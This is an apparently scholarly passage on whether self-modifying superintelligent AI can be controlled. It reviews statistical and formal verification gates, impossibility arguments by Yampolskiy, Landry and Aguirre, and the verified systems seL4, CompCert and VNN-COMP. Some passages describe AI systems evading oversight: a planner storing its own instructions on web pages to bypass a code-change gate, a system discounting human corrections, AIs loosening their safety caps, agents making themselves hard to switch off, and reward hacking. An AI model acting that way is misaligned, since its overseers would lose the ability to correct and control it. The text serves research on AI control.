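The result assumes that safe and unsafe changes stay about equally hard to tell apart. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for gates that can collect only a limited amount of evidence about each change, and note that a gate that collects more and more evidence may not be subject to the limit. Even where the limit applies, many changes may be accepted before it is reached. For tests with up to 512 observations, their bound on the number of accepted changes is too large to show when progress would stop.

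Scrivens proposes verifying changes instead of classifying them. Suppose engineers have verified one version with a safety margin *m*, and know that moving its parameters by one unit shifts its behaviour by at most *L*. Every version within a distance of *m*/*L* is safe, so the gate can accept it with no risk of error. If the gate passes half of the safe changes, it accepts 500,000 in a million, compared with 87 for the classifier.

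But all those versions lie close to the original, so the system can't go far unless someone verifies a new starting point. In a demonstration on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Scrivens estimated *L* from samples. "Safe" meant only that the model did not become much worse at predicting text. Verifying that a superintelligence will not harm people would be a very different task.

### Five accepted updates that make a system worse

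Statistical gates control errors relative to the score they measure. Moser and colleagues, whose theorem rules out a perfect gate, also show that a system can deteriorate even when its gate makes no errors as measured by that score.

Suppose there are ten tasks, and the gate counts how many the system solves within a time limit. The original system solves all ten, but always too slowly, so its tested score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the system fast at one task and unable to do another.

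| Updates accepted | Solved in time (tested score) | Solved too late | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because the tested score goes up each time. It makes no mistakes by its own standard, so none of the risk budget would be used. The example doesn't require a self-referential program or a system that is trying to deceive anyone.

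Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short time limit for routine updates and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much longer one. A long enough test after the second update would show that the true score had fallen from 10 to 8, and the builders could go back to the original.

This works only if the longer test outlasts the delay, the builders have kept the old version, and the damage is reversible. It is an open question how fast the drift could grow if the system adapted to the timetable of long tests, but builders could at least choose the test dates at random.

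### Small errors that grow

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that chooses perfectly never gets worse by the standard of its original goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that if the agent chooses only almost perfectly, the damage grows exponentially in the worst case.

Their agent discounts the future, so each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before. It can earn up to one point per step, and its choices cost it at most ε compared with perfect ones, as judged from the start. By step *t*, the value it loses from then on can be as high as

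ε / γ^(t−1)

up to the most the agent could possibly earn, which is 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, as in the chess example, that maximum is 10 points. Suppose ε is 0.01. At the start, the agent counts a loss 22 steps later at only about a tenth of its size, so it can make a modification that loses it 0.1 points by then. After 44 steps the loss can be about 1 point, and after 66 steps it can be all 10. If the agent had instead lost another 0.01 at every step, the total after 66 steps would have been only 0.66.

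A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the loss takes over 900 steps to reach its maximum. The loss from errors of knowledge doesn't grow this way. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2 points with γ = 0.9, however long it runs, because it has no reason to make itself worse by its own slightly mistaken standard.

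These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every such agent would do so badly. They assume the agent can modify itself without limit and nobody corrects it. The reassuring part of the result also depends on a strong assumption, since a utility function that is nearly right in familiar situations may be badly wrong in situations only a superintelligence would create.

### Improvements that undermine learning

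A self-modifying system can also damage its ability to learn from evidence. Wang, Dorchen and Jin's *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025, first titled "Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents") illustrates this with a system that sorts points into two groups by fitting a curve. The system may add a term to the curve whenever this improves its score. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can fit any labelling of ten points, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that it will get the eleventh right. Terms that each improve the score can therefore add up to a curve whose score no longer indicates how well it will sort new points.

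Learning theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps a general guarantee of learning from limited data if and only if the full set of rules it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Otherwise, the system might still learn well from the data it happens to get, but no guarantee would cover every kind of data.

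Their remedy is to accept a change only if it passes two gates. It must clearly improve performance on separate validation data, and it must keep the system within a family of rules with a fixed cap on flexibility. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a chosen margin.

The risk of a wrong acceptance doesn't grow with the number of changes, because a single statistical bound covers every rule under the cap. But the number of changes is limited. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best rule under the cap has an error rate of 10%, and the margin is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 changes. The proof also assumes that the data keep coming from the same source, which is doubtful for a system whose modifications change what it does and therefore what it encounters.

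Both this guarantee and the one for the Statistical Gödel Machine hold only while the system can't change the gate. Wang and colleagues point out that a system that scores itself by its own utility may have a reason to loosen the cap, and they don't claim to have solved how to guard the gate.

### Staying correctable

In the long run, the chance of repairing a fault matters as much as the chance of a fault occurring, but ordinary tests measure only a system's current behaviour. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, therefore argue that safety is a property of the system that keeps learning, not of its present behaviour. They call a system teachable if, after any sequence of modifications it is allowed to make, it can still learn from people's corrections and apply them to new cases.

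A system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections might reduce the weight it gives to corrections by 5% with every update, because corrections tend to lower its rewards. After 50 updates, the weight would be about 8% of its original value. The system might still pass every test of its behaviour, since nothing had yet called for a correction, but any fault that appeared later would be much harder to fix.

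The evidence so far that small risks add up over many modifications is weak. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier beyond a set limit, then gave it the same corrective training as a copy that had stopped at the limit. Their accuracy before the correction was almost the same, at 91.5% and 91.7%. The overtrained classifier gained about 12% less from the correction, but the gains were only about half a percentage point and varied by nearly as much from run to run. Neither classifier modified itself, so the study illustrates the idea but doesn't show that self-modifying systems become less teachable.

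One objection is that hard limits on what a system can do are safer than relying on its willingness to learn. Wang and colleagues agree that such limits are often the best immediate defence, but argue that limits don't ensure people can teach the system something new when circumstances change. They propose giving each new version a fixed set of corrections and checking whether its behaviour also changes in cases the corrections didn't cover.

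A gate could then reject any modification that would weaken the system's response to correction below a fixed floor. Without that floor, a 1% loss at each change would leave the response only about 37% as strong after 100 changes.

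## Do the general arguments that control must fail succeed?

None of the theorems about gates, proofs or accumulated risk rules out every way of controlling a superintelligence, because each leaves open another method or a lower standard of success. A few writers argue that control must fail whatever the method, based on what it means to control something, on natural selection, or on how slowly people think compared with machines.

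### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does | What the passenger loses |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | Safety, because the car takes orders almost literally |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder | Some say over where and when it stops |
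| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop | More say, because the car acts on its guess |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and drives to the gym, because exercise would do the passenger good | Control, because the car decides |

The argument works inwards from the two extremes:

- Under explicit control people are in charge, but some of their orders are ambiguous, contradictory or malicious, and the AI carries them out.
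- Under delegated control the AI is in charge, so people are not.
- Implicit and aligned control lie in between, and each gains safety only by giving up some control.
- So people can't have complete control and complete safety at once.

In Yampolskiy's words, humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both".

The car example only weakly supports the third premise. A passenger who asks to stop presumably doesn't want a lorry to hit the car from behind, so waiting for the hard shoulder is both safer and closer to what the passenger wanted. Control and safety conflict only when someone understands the danger and wants to go ahead anyway, or wants to hurt other people.

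Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a more formal reason for doubt. They define a kind of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and prove that an agent with this property shuts down when it should, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user. The proof doesn't show how to give a superintelligence this property, and it covers harm only to the user, not to other people. But it suggests that the conflict isn't built into the idea of control.

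Malicious users are a harder case, because an AI that obeys everyone will obey a murderer. Yampolskiy argues that if it refuses murderers, the rest of us also lose the freedom to use it as we see fit. That is true, but banks restrict a similar freedom when they stop people from emptying strangers' accounts, and few customers feel that they have lost control of their money. Yampolskiy also quotes a proof that no solution can be global, because anyone who got hold of a provably safe AI program could remove the safety features and distribute the result. This is a good reason to guard the code, but the original program would still be safe.

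Yampolskiy has a different objection to delegated control, such as Yudkowsky's past proposal that an AI should carry out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had developed further together. Yampolskiy objects that those improved people would not be us. They might decide that nobody should have children, and an AI that acted on their values would be imposing them on us. He adds that an adviser with exactly our values would be of little use, but a doctor can share a patient's wish to get better and still be useful by knowing more medicine. His objection to replacing people's present wishes with predicted ones seems right, though, and it is a reason for people to keep some power to say no.

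Yampolskiy allows for a compromise in which people give up some capability in return for some control. Such a system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. The argument rules out only 100% certainty of both control and safety.

### An order to disobey

Yampolskiy offers a short proof against explicit control, modelled on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). If someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!", it can obey only by disobeying, and if it disobeys, it hasn't followed the order. So no AI can obey every order a person could give.

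The proof is valid, but nobody needs an AI that obeys every possible order. A soldier can't carry out the order "Disobey!" either, yet armies control their soldiers well enough. An AI could reply that the order makes no sense and still stop the car when asked. The order resembles the self-referential patch that defeats a perfect gate, and builders can deal with it just as easily, by letting the system reject it.

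### Why a thermostat can't be perfect

Yampolskiy also collects limits from other fields. One, from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby, is that a controller that works by correcting errors can't be 100% effective. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when the room gets too cold. If it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would never detect a deviation, so it would have no information about when to act.

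The limit doesn't matter for a thermostat, where trial and error works because an error of half a degree hurts nobody. But people might not survive a superintelligence's first serious error, and then nobody could learn from it. This supports the claim that people can't rely on correcting errors after the fact, which is narrower than Yampolskiy's claim.

Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. To control a superintelligence, then, people might need a model of a mind more complex than their own. In practice, though, a useful regulator can work by modeling only what it is meant to hold steady. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without tracking each molecule of air.

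### A perpetual safety machine

In a podcast interview, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break this and many other arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. Their reconstruction goes roughly as follows:

- Controlling a superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual safety machine, and perpetual motion machines are physically impossible.
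- AI systems will keep improving and learning, and will eventually modify themselves, while interacting with the world and with malicious people.
- Permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has managed with any complex program.
- Formal verification never reaches certainty, and a self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself, where no guarantee holds.
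- With an existential risk there is no second chance.
- So nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

The comparison with perpetual motion adds little. Perpetual motion machines are impossible because they would break the laws of thermodynamics, but no comparable law sets a minimum for the risk from a superintelligence.

The premise about bugs is too strong, because many bugs are harmless. A planner could misspell a street name for years without endangering anyone. People need only a high probability that the system has no catastrophic bugs. To keep that probability high over a very long period or many modifications, the risk per year or per modification would have to keep shrinking. This is demanding, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

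The point about code stored elsewhere is more useful. Suppose a gate checks every change to the planner's code, and the planner can read and write web pages. The planner could post instructions for itself on a page and follow them later, and the gate would detect no change. Builders could restrict what the planner reads, or treat anything it acts on as part of its code, but both get harder the more the system interacts with the world.

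According to Koçak and colleagues, Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun also disagree about whether people would get a second chance after a failure, and about how fast new capabilities will arrive. They agree about what today's AI can do and that human extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and people to develop countermeasures, as they have for earlier technologies. For example, if an AI tries to manipulate someone, he expects that person's own AI assistant to be at least as smart and to block the attempt, as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

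LeCun's example assumes that people can control the assistant, which is the point in dispute. But Yampolskiy also relies on forecasts, and his forecast that people will get only one chance can't show that they would fail. Koçak and colleagues found that the podcast's guests differed over existential risk mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect.

### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy thinks researchers should establish that the control problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and calls this standard practice in computer science. But researchers often work on problems without knowing whether they can be solved. For example, the collaboration that settled the five-state busy beaver problem had no guarantee in advance that anyone could determine whether the last few machines halt.

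The lack of a proof that control is possible also doesn't prove that it is impossible. Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable within ten years or provably impossible, and that early failures are weak evidence of how hard a problem is. By that rule of thumb, the search for agents that can trust their successors, which goes back to at least 2013, should have produced a solution or a proof of impossibility by now. It has produced neither, perhaps because the problem isn't a clean one.

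Yampolskiy's 2022 paper says that nobody knows the status of the control problem with any confidence, but also that the problem is not solvable. Yampolskiy's *Building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette* says more bluntly that one can demonstrate that no solution exists. It argues that control requires people to explain and predict an AI's choices and to verify those explanations and predictions, and that nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, even knowing its goals. But control doesn't always require exact prediction, because people can sometimes be confident of an outcome without knowing the steps, as when they expect a chess grandmaster to win without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play.

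It makes more sense to demand a proof before building a superintelligence than before doing research. Research is how anyone would find a proof that control is possible or impossible, and a failed research project usually does little harm. A company that builds a superintelligence without knowing whether anyone can control it takes a much larger risk.

### Selection for whatever keeps the machines going

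Ellen, in *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, presents an argument by Forrest Landry, Ellen's mentor, about machinery that learns and can run and repair itself without people. A fully automated economy would count. The argument has four premises:

- Parts wear out, so the machinery must keep making new ones, and its code keeps changing as it learns.
- Every part affects its surroundings in many ways. If some of these effects happen to help parts of that kind last longer or get copied, such parts become more common, whether or not the system intended it.
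- A control system can detect and correct only a tiny share of these effects.
- The conditions that suit hardware and its production are mostly different from the conditions that people need.

Ellen and Landry conclude that the machinery would gradually change the planet until people could no longer live on it.

Suppose the machinery runs thousands of chip factories, and some of them happen to dry out the surrounding air. If dry air makes their equipment last longer, those factories will produce more parts, including parts for new factories that run the same software. The land around them will become drier, although no part of the system planned it.

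Ellen calls this substrate-needs convergence. It differs from Omohundro's drives, which come from a system's pursuit of its own goals. Here the initial goals hardly matter, because selection acts on side effects. Landry estimates that it would cause extinctions across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. That is far faster than biological evolution, because machines can copy code easily, make new parts in days or months, and reuse existing functions.

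Ellen distinguishes the claim that nobody can guarantee that the risk of human extinction will stay below any reasonable level from the stronger claim that the chance of extinction approaches certainty over time.

Ellen argues that a superintelligence might fail to notice and stop such changes, however capable it is. A rat is far more capable than the single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, yet the parasite makes infected rats attracted to the smell of cat urine, so cats eat them and the parasite can reproduce. Ellen thinks machinery would resist even less, because changes that help it spread do it no harm. Selection would remove the safeguards that people had built in, because they would hinder that spread.

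### Sacred cows and spare safeguards

One commenter on the post accepted that this pressure exists but doubted that it was irresistible. The commenter argued that a culture can forgo an advantage for a long time, as India's Hindu majority has by refusing to eat cattle, and that a civilisation of AIs might protect the natural world in the same way. Ellen replied that cows and people need much the same environment, and that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old. Restraint among machines would also have to be almost universal, since a single group that kept expanding could eventually kill everyone.

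The commenter also suggested that a superintelligence could keep conditions stable for aeons with many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ellen answered that this works for aircraft software because engineers know what has to stay safe and conditions are stable enough, but that machinery that learns would keep changing in ways its original safeguards could not contain.

The hardest question for Ellen came from a commenter who asked why control should be impossible for every possible mind. The commenter thought it would be easy to describe toy worlds in which an intelligent system manages its own evolution, so something about the real world would have to prevent it. Ellen answered that control and evolution both work through feedback, but that evolution can work through any physical effect, while control can work only through the few that a system can measure and influence. Another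 reader still thought Ellen had asserted the claim more than proven it. When a different commenter expected a capable, aligned AI to keep its successors aligned, Ellen replied that the burden of proof was on the commenter.

Ellen is probably right that control reaches far fewer effects than evolution does, but it doesn't follow that control must fail. A controller can hold an important quantity steady without tracking everything that influences it, as a thermostat does. To keep the air breathable, a system would have to measure oxygen and a limited number of poisons and correct them when they changed, but it wouldn't need to find out which part of which factory was responsible. Ellen calls temperature and pressure misleading examples, because the hardware would need innumerable other conditions as well. But anything that harmed people all over the world for decades would show up in their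 health, if nowhere else, and slow damage leaves time to respond.

The system would respond only if its parts that protect people had also survived selection. Ellen and Landry need to prove that those parts wouldn't survive. Selection requires differences that copies inherit and competition in which those differences affect the outcome. A system could reduce both by comparing its copies with a protected original and shutting down any that deviated from it. Ellen points out that some variation would remain, because perfect copies of hardware are infeasible and learning keeps changing the code, but this doesn't show that selection must eliminate the safeguards.

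The argument also applies only to machinery that no longer needs people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a process that could begin earlier, while people still do the selecting. It predicts that companies and governments will adopt the AI agents that best help them beat their rivals, and that those agents will tend to be deceptive, seek power and have weak moral constraints. Some will make themselves essential to power grids or financial systems, which will make them hard to switch off. These are predictions about what competition tends to produce, and people could change the outcome by changing what they reward.

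Ellen also asks whether the foundation Open Philanthropy, which has bet tens of millions of dollars on research that assumes a solution exists, should spend a few million on finding out whether the problem is unsolvable. Spending that money seems sensible even for people who find Landry's argument unconvincing.

### A chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, sets a higher standard than keeping changes within chosen limits. For meaningful control, people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre gives three reasons why they could not do this with a superintelligence:

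- Control is adversarial, and people would face an opponent that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are.
- Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think so much faster and more deeply than people that their control would be impossible or meaningless.
- Competition, economic pressure to delegate and the spread of autonomous systems would undermine strong safeguards.

If this is right, a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating, because the winner would not control it for long.

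The adversarial argument applies only if alignment has already failed, because a system that accepted correction would not be an opponent, however capable it was. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a similar conflict between people and highly capable agents, but makes it conditional on the agents having problematic objectives and seeking power.

The argument from speed is meant to cover that case as well. In its analogy, a human chief executive experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company lives through nearly 17 days. An hour the executive spends checking a decision delays it by 50 hours for the company. Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that the employees mean well but gradually find ways to work around the executive to keep the company moving.

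Aguirre had already argued against building superintelligence in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In an online companion to that essay, Aguirre gives a more extreme example than the slow executive, asking the reader to imagine being a newly created AI that is loyal to its creator, a potted fern. The AI can ask the fern one question a week and must make many other decisions alone, so the fern is hardly in control.

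Both analogies are persuasive about day-to-day supervision, because people couldn't approve every decision of a superintelligence without making it nearly useless. But a person, unlike a fern, can set limits in advance. The slow executive could forbid the company to sign any large contract without approval, and the company would have to wait. A gate for self-modification works the same way. If no change takes effect until people approve it, their slowness delays the system but doesn't let it bypass them.

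Requiring human approval slows self-modification. If a company takes a month to approve each change and a rival's system modifies itself every day, the rival's system makes about 30 changes for each one the company approves. The pressure to skip the check could be enormous, but this argument is about what companies are likely to do under competition, not whether control is possible.

Complexity is a more serious obstacle than speed, because extra time doesn't help reviewers who could never understand the patch. They would have to rely on a proof, another AI or the system's own explanation, and would need a reason to trust whichever they chose.

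People could also lose some of the five abilities and keep others. They can switch off a machine they don't understand, as long as it doesn't resist and they can manage without it. A loyal system could stay within boundaries people set, even if nobody could follow its reasoning. Its self-modification would then be under control in one important sense, but people might no longer understand the system well enough to know when to change the boundaries.

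Aguirre accepts that a technical route to a controlled superintelligence might exist. It would involve formally verified systems, extreme care and a gradual expansion of what the systems can do, and the industry would have to reverse nearly all of its present priorities. *Control Inversion* therefore makes a case against the current path but does not prove that every path fails.

Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, thinks such arguments are getting harder to rebut. Deployed systems now show problems that Aguirre and others predicted years ago, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. That record is a good reason to take their other predictions seriously, but it is stronger evidence that builders control today's systems imperfectly than that nobody could control a future one.

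### Would self-modification alone bring runaway power?

Some sceptics reject an assumption behind much of this worry, that a system could rapidly become far more capable than people by modifying itself. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from a formula of Bostrom's for the growth of intelligence, *I*:

dI/dt = O / R

Here *O* is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, its resistance to improvement. If *O* grows in proportion to *I* while *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance may also grow, because a system will probably find the easy improvements first. Suppose *I* starts at 1 and *O* equals *I*. If *R* stays at 10, *I* reaches about 22,000 after 100 units of time. If *R* is instead 9 + *I*, which also starts at 10, *I* reaches only about 64 in the same time and then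 grows at a nearly steady rate.

Benthall then argues that recalcitrance is high for prediction, which many other abilities depend on. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only until it reaches the limits of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence, without using evidence. To get better data, it has to interact with the world. Rewriting its own code is therefore not enough. It must also acquire hardware and data, which may become harder to find. Benthall concludes that people should worry about access to data instead, but concedes that the argument is not decisive.

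These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show that any existing system is close to them. Hardware has been less of a barrier than the argument implies, because companies supply it on a huge scale. Clark reports that Facebook has built software for training models on more than 100,000 graphics processors at once. Clark also describes a study by Stanford University and Together AI in which models that run on personal computers became 5.3 times as accurate per watt within two years, through better model designs and training as well as better chips.

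Recent gains in AI have made Benthall's advice to worry about something else outdated, but they haven't refuted the formula, because they came from companies with new chips and methods rather than from an isolated system rewriting its own code. That distinction matters less than in 2015, since companies now use one generation of models to help build the next and have strong reasons to give it more hardware and data. Even steady growth could eventually produce a superintelligence, and people would still have to control how it changed itself.

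*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives a different reason for doubt, much like Salib's later argument that AIs would fear their successors. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips could switch on a second AI that specialises in accumulating power. The second AI would keep all the resources for itself, so under the model's assumptions, the first never switches it on. The first AI does switch on an AI that only does research, because it can control that one.

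This reassurance, like Salib's, depends on control being difficult, so people who use the model to dismiss the risk of runaway power can't also assume that control is easy.

### Impossible, difficult or unproved

Some of these arguments show that a particular kind of control is impossible, others show that control would be difficult, and the rest depend on a premise that nobody has proved.

| Argument | What it supports | Missing step |
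|---|---|---|
| Order to disobey | Impossibility of obeying every order | Why anyone would need total obedience |
| Four kinds of control | Impossibility of obeying everyone while keeping everyone safe | Why limited control would not be enough |
| Perpetual safety machine | Difficulty of keeping complex software safe for ever | Why the risk can't stay low |
| Speed, complexity and competition | Difficulty of supervising a superintelligence | Why limits set in advance must fail |
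| Adversarial control | Danger if the system's goals are wrong | Why the goals must be wrong |
| Substrate-needs convergence | Possible long-term pressure against safeguards | Why the safeguards must lose |
| Benthall's recalcitrance | Possible limits on an intelligence explosion | Why improvement gets harder soon enough |

To meet Yudkowsky's 2006 criterion, an impossibility proof must show that total risk can't stay low over many rounds of self-modification, not just that safety can't be certain. Ellen and Landry's stronger claim would meet this criterion for machinery that no longer needs people, because under that claim the chance of extinction approaches certainty. To establish the claim, they would have to prove that selection defeats every possible safeguard, including any that a superintelligence might design to protect people.

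## How much can formal guarantees cover in real engineering?

No theorem shows that every superintelligence is uncontrollable, and engineers already prove that particular programs do what their specifications require. One such program has been in use for over 15 years without anyone finding an error in the part that the proof covers. But these programs are tiny compared with a modern AI system, and their intended behavior is much easier to specify.

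### The parts of a formal guarantee

A formal guarantee needs a specification and a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The model might include what each processor instruction does and whether the network can lose messages. A proof derives the specification from the model. A checker, ideally a small program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones.

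Suppose a water tank loses a tenth of its contents every hour, and a controller can add up to 1 cubic metre in that time. If the tank holds *x* cubic metres now, an hour later it holds

x′ = 0.9x + u, where 0 ≤ u ≤ 1

The specification is that the tank never holds more than 10 cubic metres at the end of an hour. If *x* is at most 10, then x′ is at most 9 + 1 = 10, so a tank that starts within the limit stays within it for ever. The proof holds for any controller, even one that rewrites itself every night, as long as the valve can't let in more than 1 cubic metre an hour.

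Any of the four parts can fail. The specification is wrong if the floor under the tank can carry only 8 cubic metres, and the model is wrong if rain gets in. The proof may be about last year's valve instead of the current one, or a bug in the checker may cause it to accept a faulty proof.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls which other programs can use the memory and the processor. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, counts 8,700 lines of C code in the original version, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof took up 200,000 lines, about 27 for each verified line of code, and would fill roughly 3,500 printed pages. Design, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, including the development of new tools.

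The team found 144 faults in the C code while working on the proof, after early use had turned up only 16. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. Since then, people have found small faults in every kind of unverified code around it, including the code that starts the kernel and the parts that rely on assumptions about the hardware and compiler.

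Later proofs show that the kernel stops programs from changing data without authorisation. The proofs don't depend on what those programs are trying to do, so they apply to malicious programs as well as faulty ones. In principle, if the proofs' assumptions hold, even a superintelligence running on seL4 couldn't overwrite memory it has no permission to change. But someone has to set the permissions correctly, the hardware has to work as the model describes, and no kernel can stop a permitted message from persuading the person who reads it.

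For a system that modifies itself, the effort of updating a proof matters as much as the effort of writing it. When the seL4 team added a function that combined several existing ones, it took a day to write and less than a person-week to verify. Another new feature changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions that many other parts of the proof relied on. If a superintelligence redesigned its own planner, the changes would probably resemble the second case more often than the first.

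### A compiler and its blind spots

CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C code into processor instructions. Its proof shows that the translated program behaves as the original does, wherever the rules of C define that behaviour. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined everything that users must trust without proof. None of the known faults were in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which writes out the processor instructions, and one of them produced wrong code without warning on four types of processor.

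Other compilers have done much worse than CompCert. Researchers who tested 11 C compilers with randomly generated programs reported 325 bugs. They found some in CompCert's unverified parts, and its main developer responded by extending the proof. They then spent about six years of processor time testing a newer version and found no program that it translated wrongly.

Monniaux and Boulmé describe a fault in CompCert that is a warning for anyone who hopes to verify a long series of modifications. On some processors, CompCert's model left out the fact that certain instructions overwrite the register holding a function's return address. This did no harm because the compiler didn't rely on that register at those points. But if a developer had added a common optimisation that saves time by not storing the return address elsewhere, the proof would still have succeeded and the compiler would have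 produced broken programs.

A mistake in the model that the proofs share can be harmless in one version of a system and dangerous in the next, even if every version has a valid proof. Builders who rely on a chain of proofs would have to recheck the model whenever a modification starts to depend on a new part of it.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang et al., 2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it even if messages get lost or a server crashes. The rules for reaching agreement, known as protocols, are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

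In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, although mature unverified systems have many. They found 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so IronFleet's servers kept track of requests and ignored duplicates. Without that safeguard, a single request to add 1 to a counter could add 2. Fonseca and colleagues removed the safeguard by changing seven lines of code, and the system still passed verification because the specification didn't require it. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correct behaviour didn't include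 this requirement. Experts therefore disagreed about what the specification should contain even for a counter.

A more alarming bug in IronFleet's tools made them report that any code had passed if the program that searched for proofs crashed. That program did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible files. Verdi's proof ignored the possibility of running out of a type of memory called the stack. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a verified function on another server used up its stack, and that server crashed.

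Fonseca and colleagues also found that the bugs were concentrated in a few hundred lines at the edges of the verified parts. Their tests for those edges detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One test deliberately damages the code and checks whether verification fails. If verification still succeeds, the specification is probably missing something. Builders of a gate for self-modification could test their specification the same way, by submitting patches they know are bad.

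### Why neural networks are harder

Programmers write ordinary code in parts with known purposes, so engineers can verify one part at a time. A neural network consists of numbers that nobody chose individually. Verification tools therefore treat it as one large formula and try to prove that certain inputs never produce certain outputs.

Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into 0. Suppose a network takes an input *x* between −1 and 1 and adds up the outputs of two units:

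output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The output is never more than 1, because one of the two units is always 0. But a tool that bounds each unit separately proves only that the output is at most 2, because each unit can be as high as 1. To prove the tighter limit, the tool has to handle positive and negative inputs separately. Each split can double the number of cases, so 50 units can lead to 2^50, or about 10^15. The best tools avoid most of the splits by calculating tighter limits first.

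Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 sets of test problems, including these:

| What the network does | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controls a model of a small drone | 275 | The controller is stable |
| Classifies images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
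| Predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Small changes in the input have limited effects, or predictions stay within a given range |
| Generates images of a vehicle at a chosen distance | 500,000 to 68 million | A second network's estimate of the distance is close to the chosen one |
| Classifies photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change slightly |

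The organisers set these problems, but the tools did not necessarily solve them all within the time limits. The parameter counts make the field look more advanced than it is. Some of the problems for the largest network involve changing a single pixel, which is much easier to analyse than changing the whole image. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify, so the competition uses versions with only two or three layers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in the table.

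Most of the properties are also modest. A proof that small changes to an image won't change the label the network gives it covers only images very close to that one. It provides no evidence that the network is right about a different image, and the two transformers classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a vehicle 20 metres away", so the image generator's specification relies on a second neural network to estimate the distance. A proof would therefore show only that the second network's estimate is 20 metres. People would need some other reason to believe that the estimate matches the picture.

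One of the competing tools can also handle larger networks with a statistical method, but that method gives only probabilistic guarantees. In a self-modifying system, the risks would again add up over many changes.

### "Does no harm" as a specification

Specifying that an AI does no harm is even harder. One form of specification in ARIA's programme for safe AI, described below, would limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. This is precise enough for a proof only after someone has decided which outcomes are harmful, how likely they are allowed to be and what doing nothing means.

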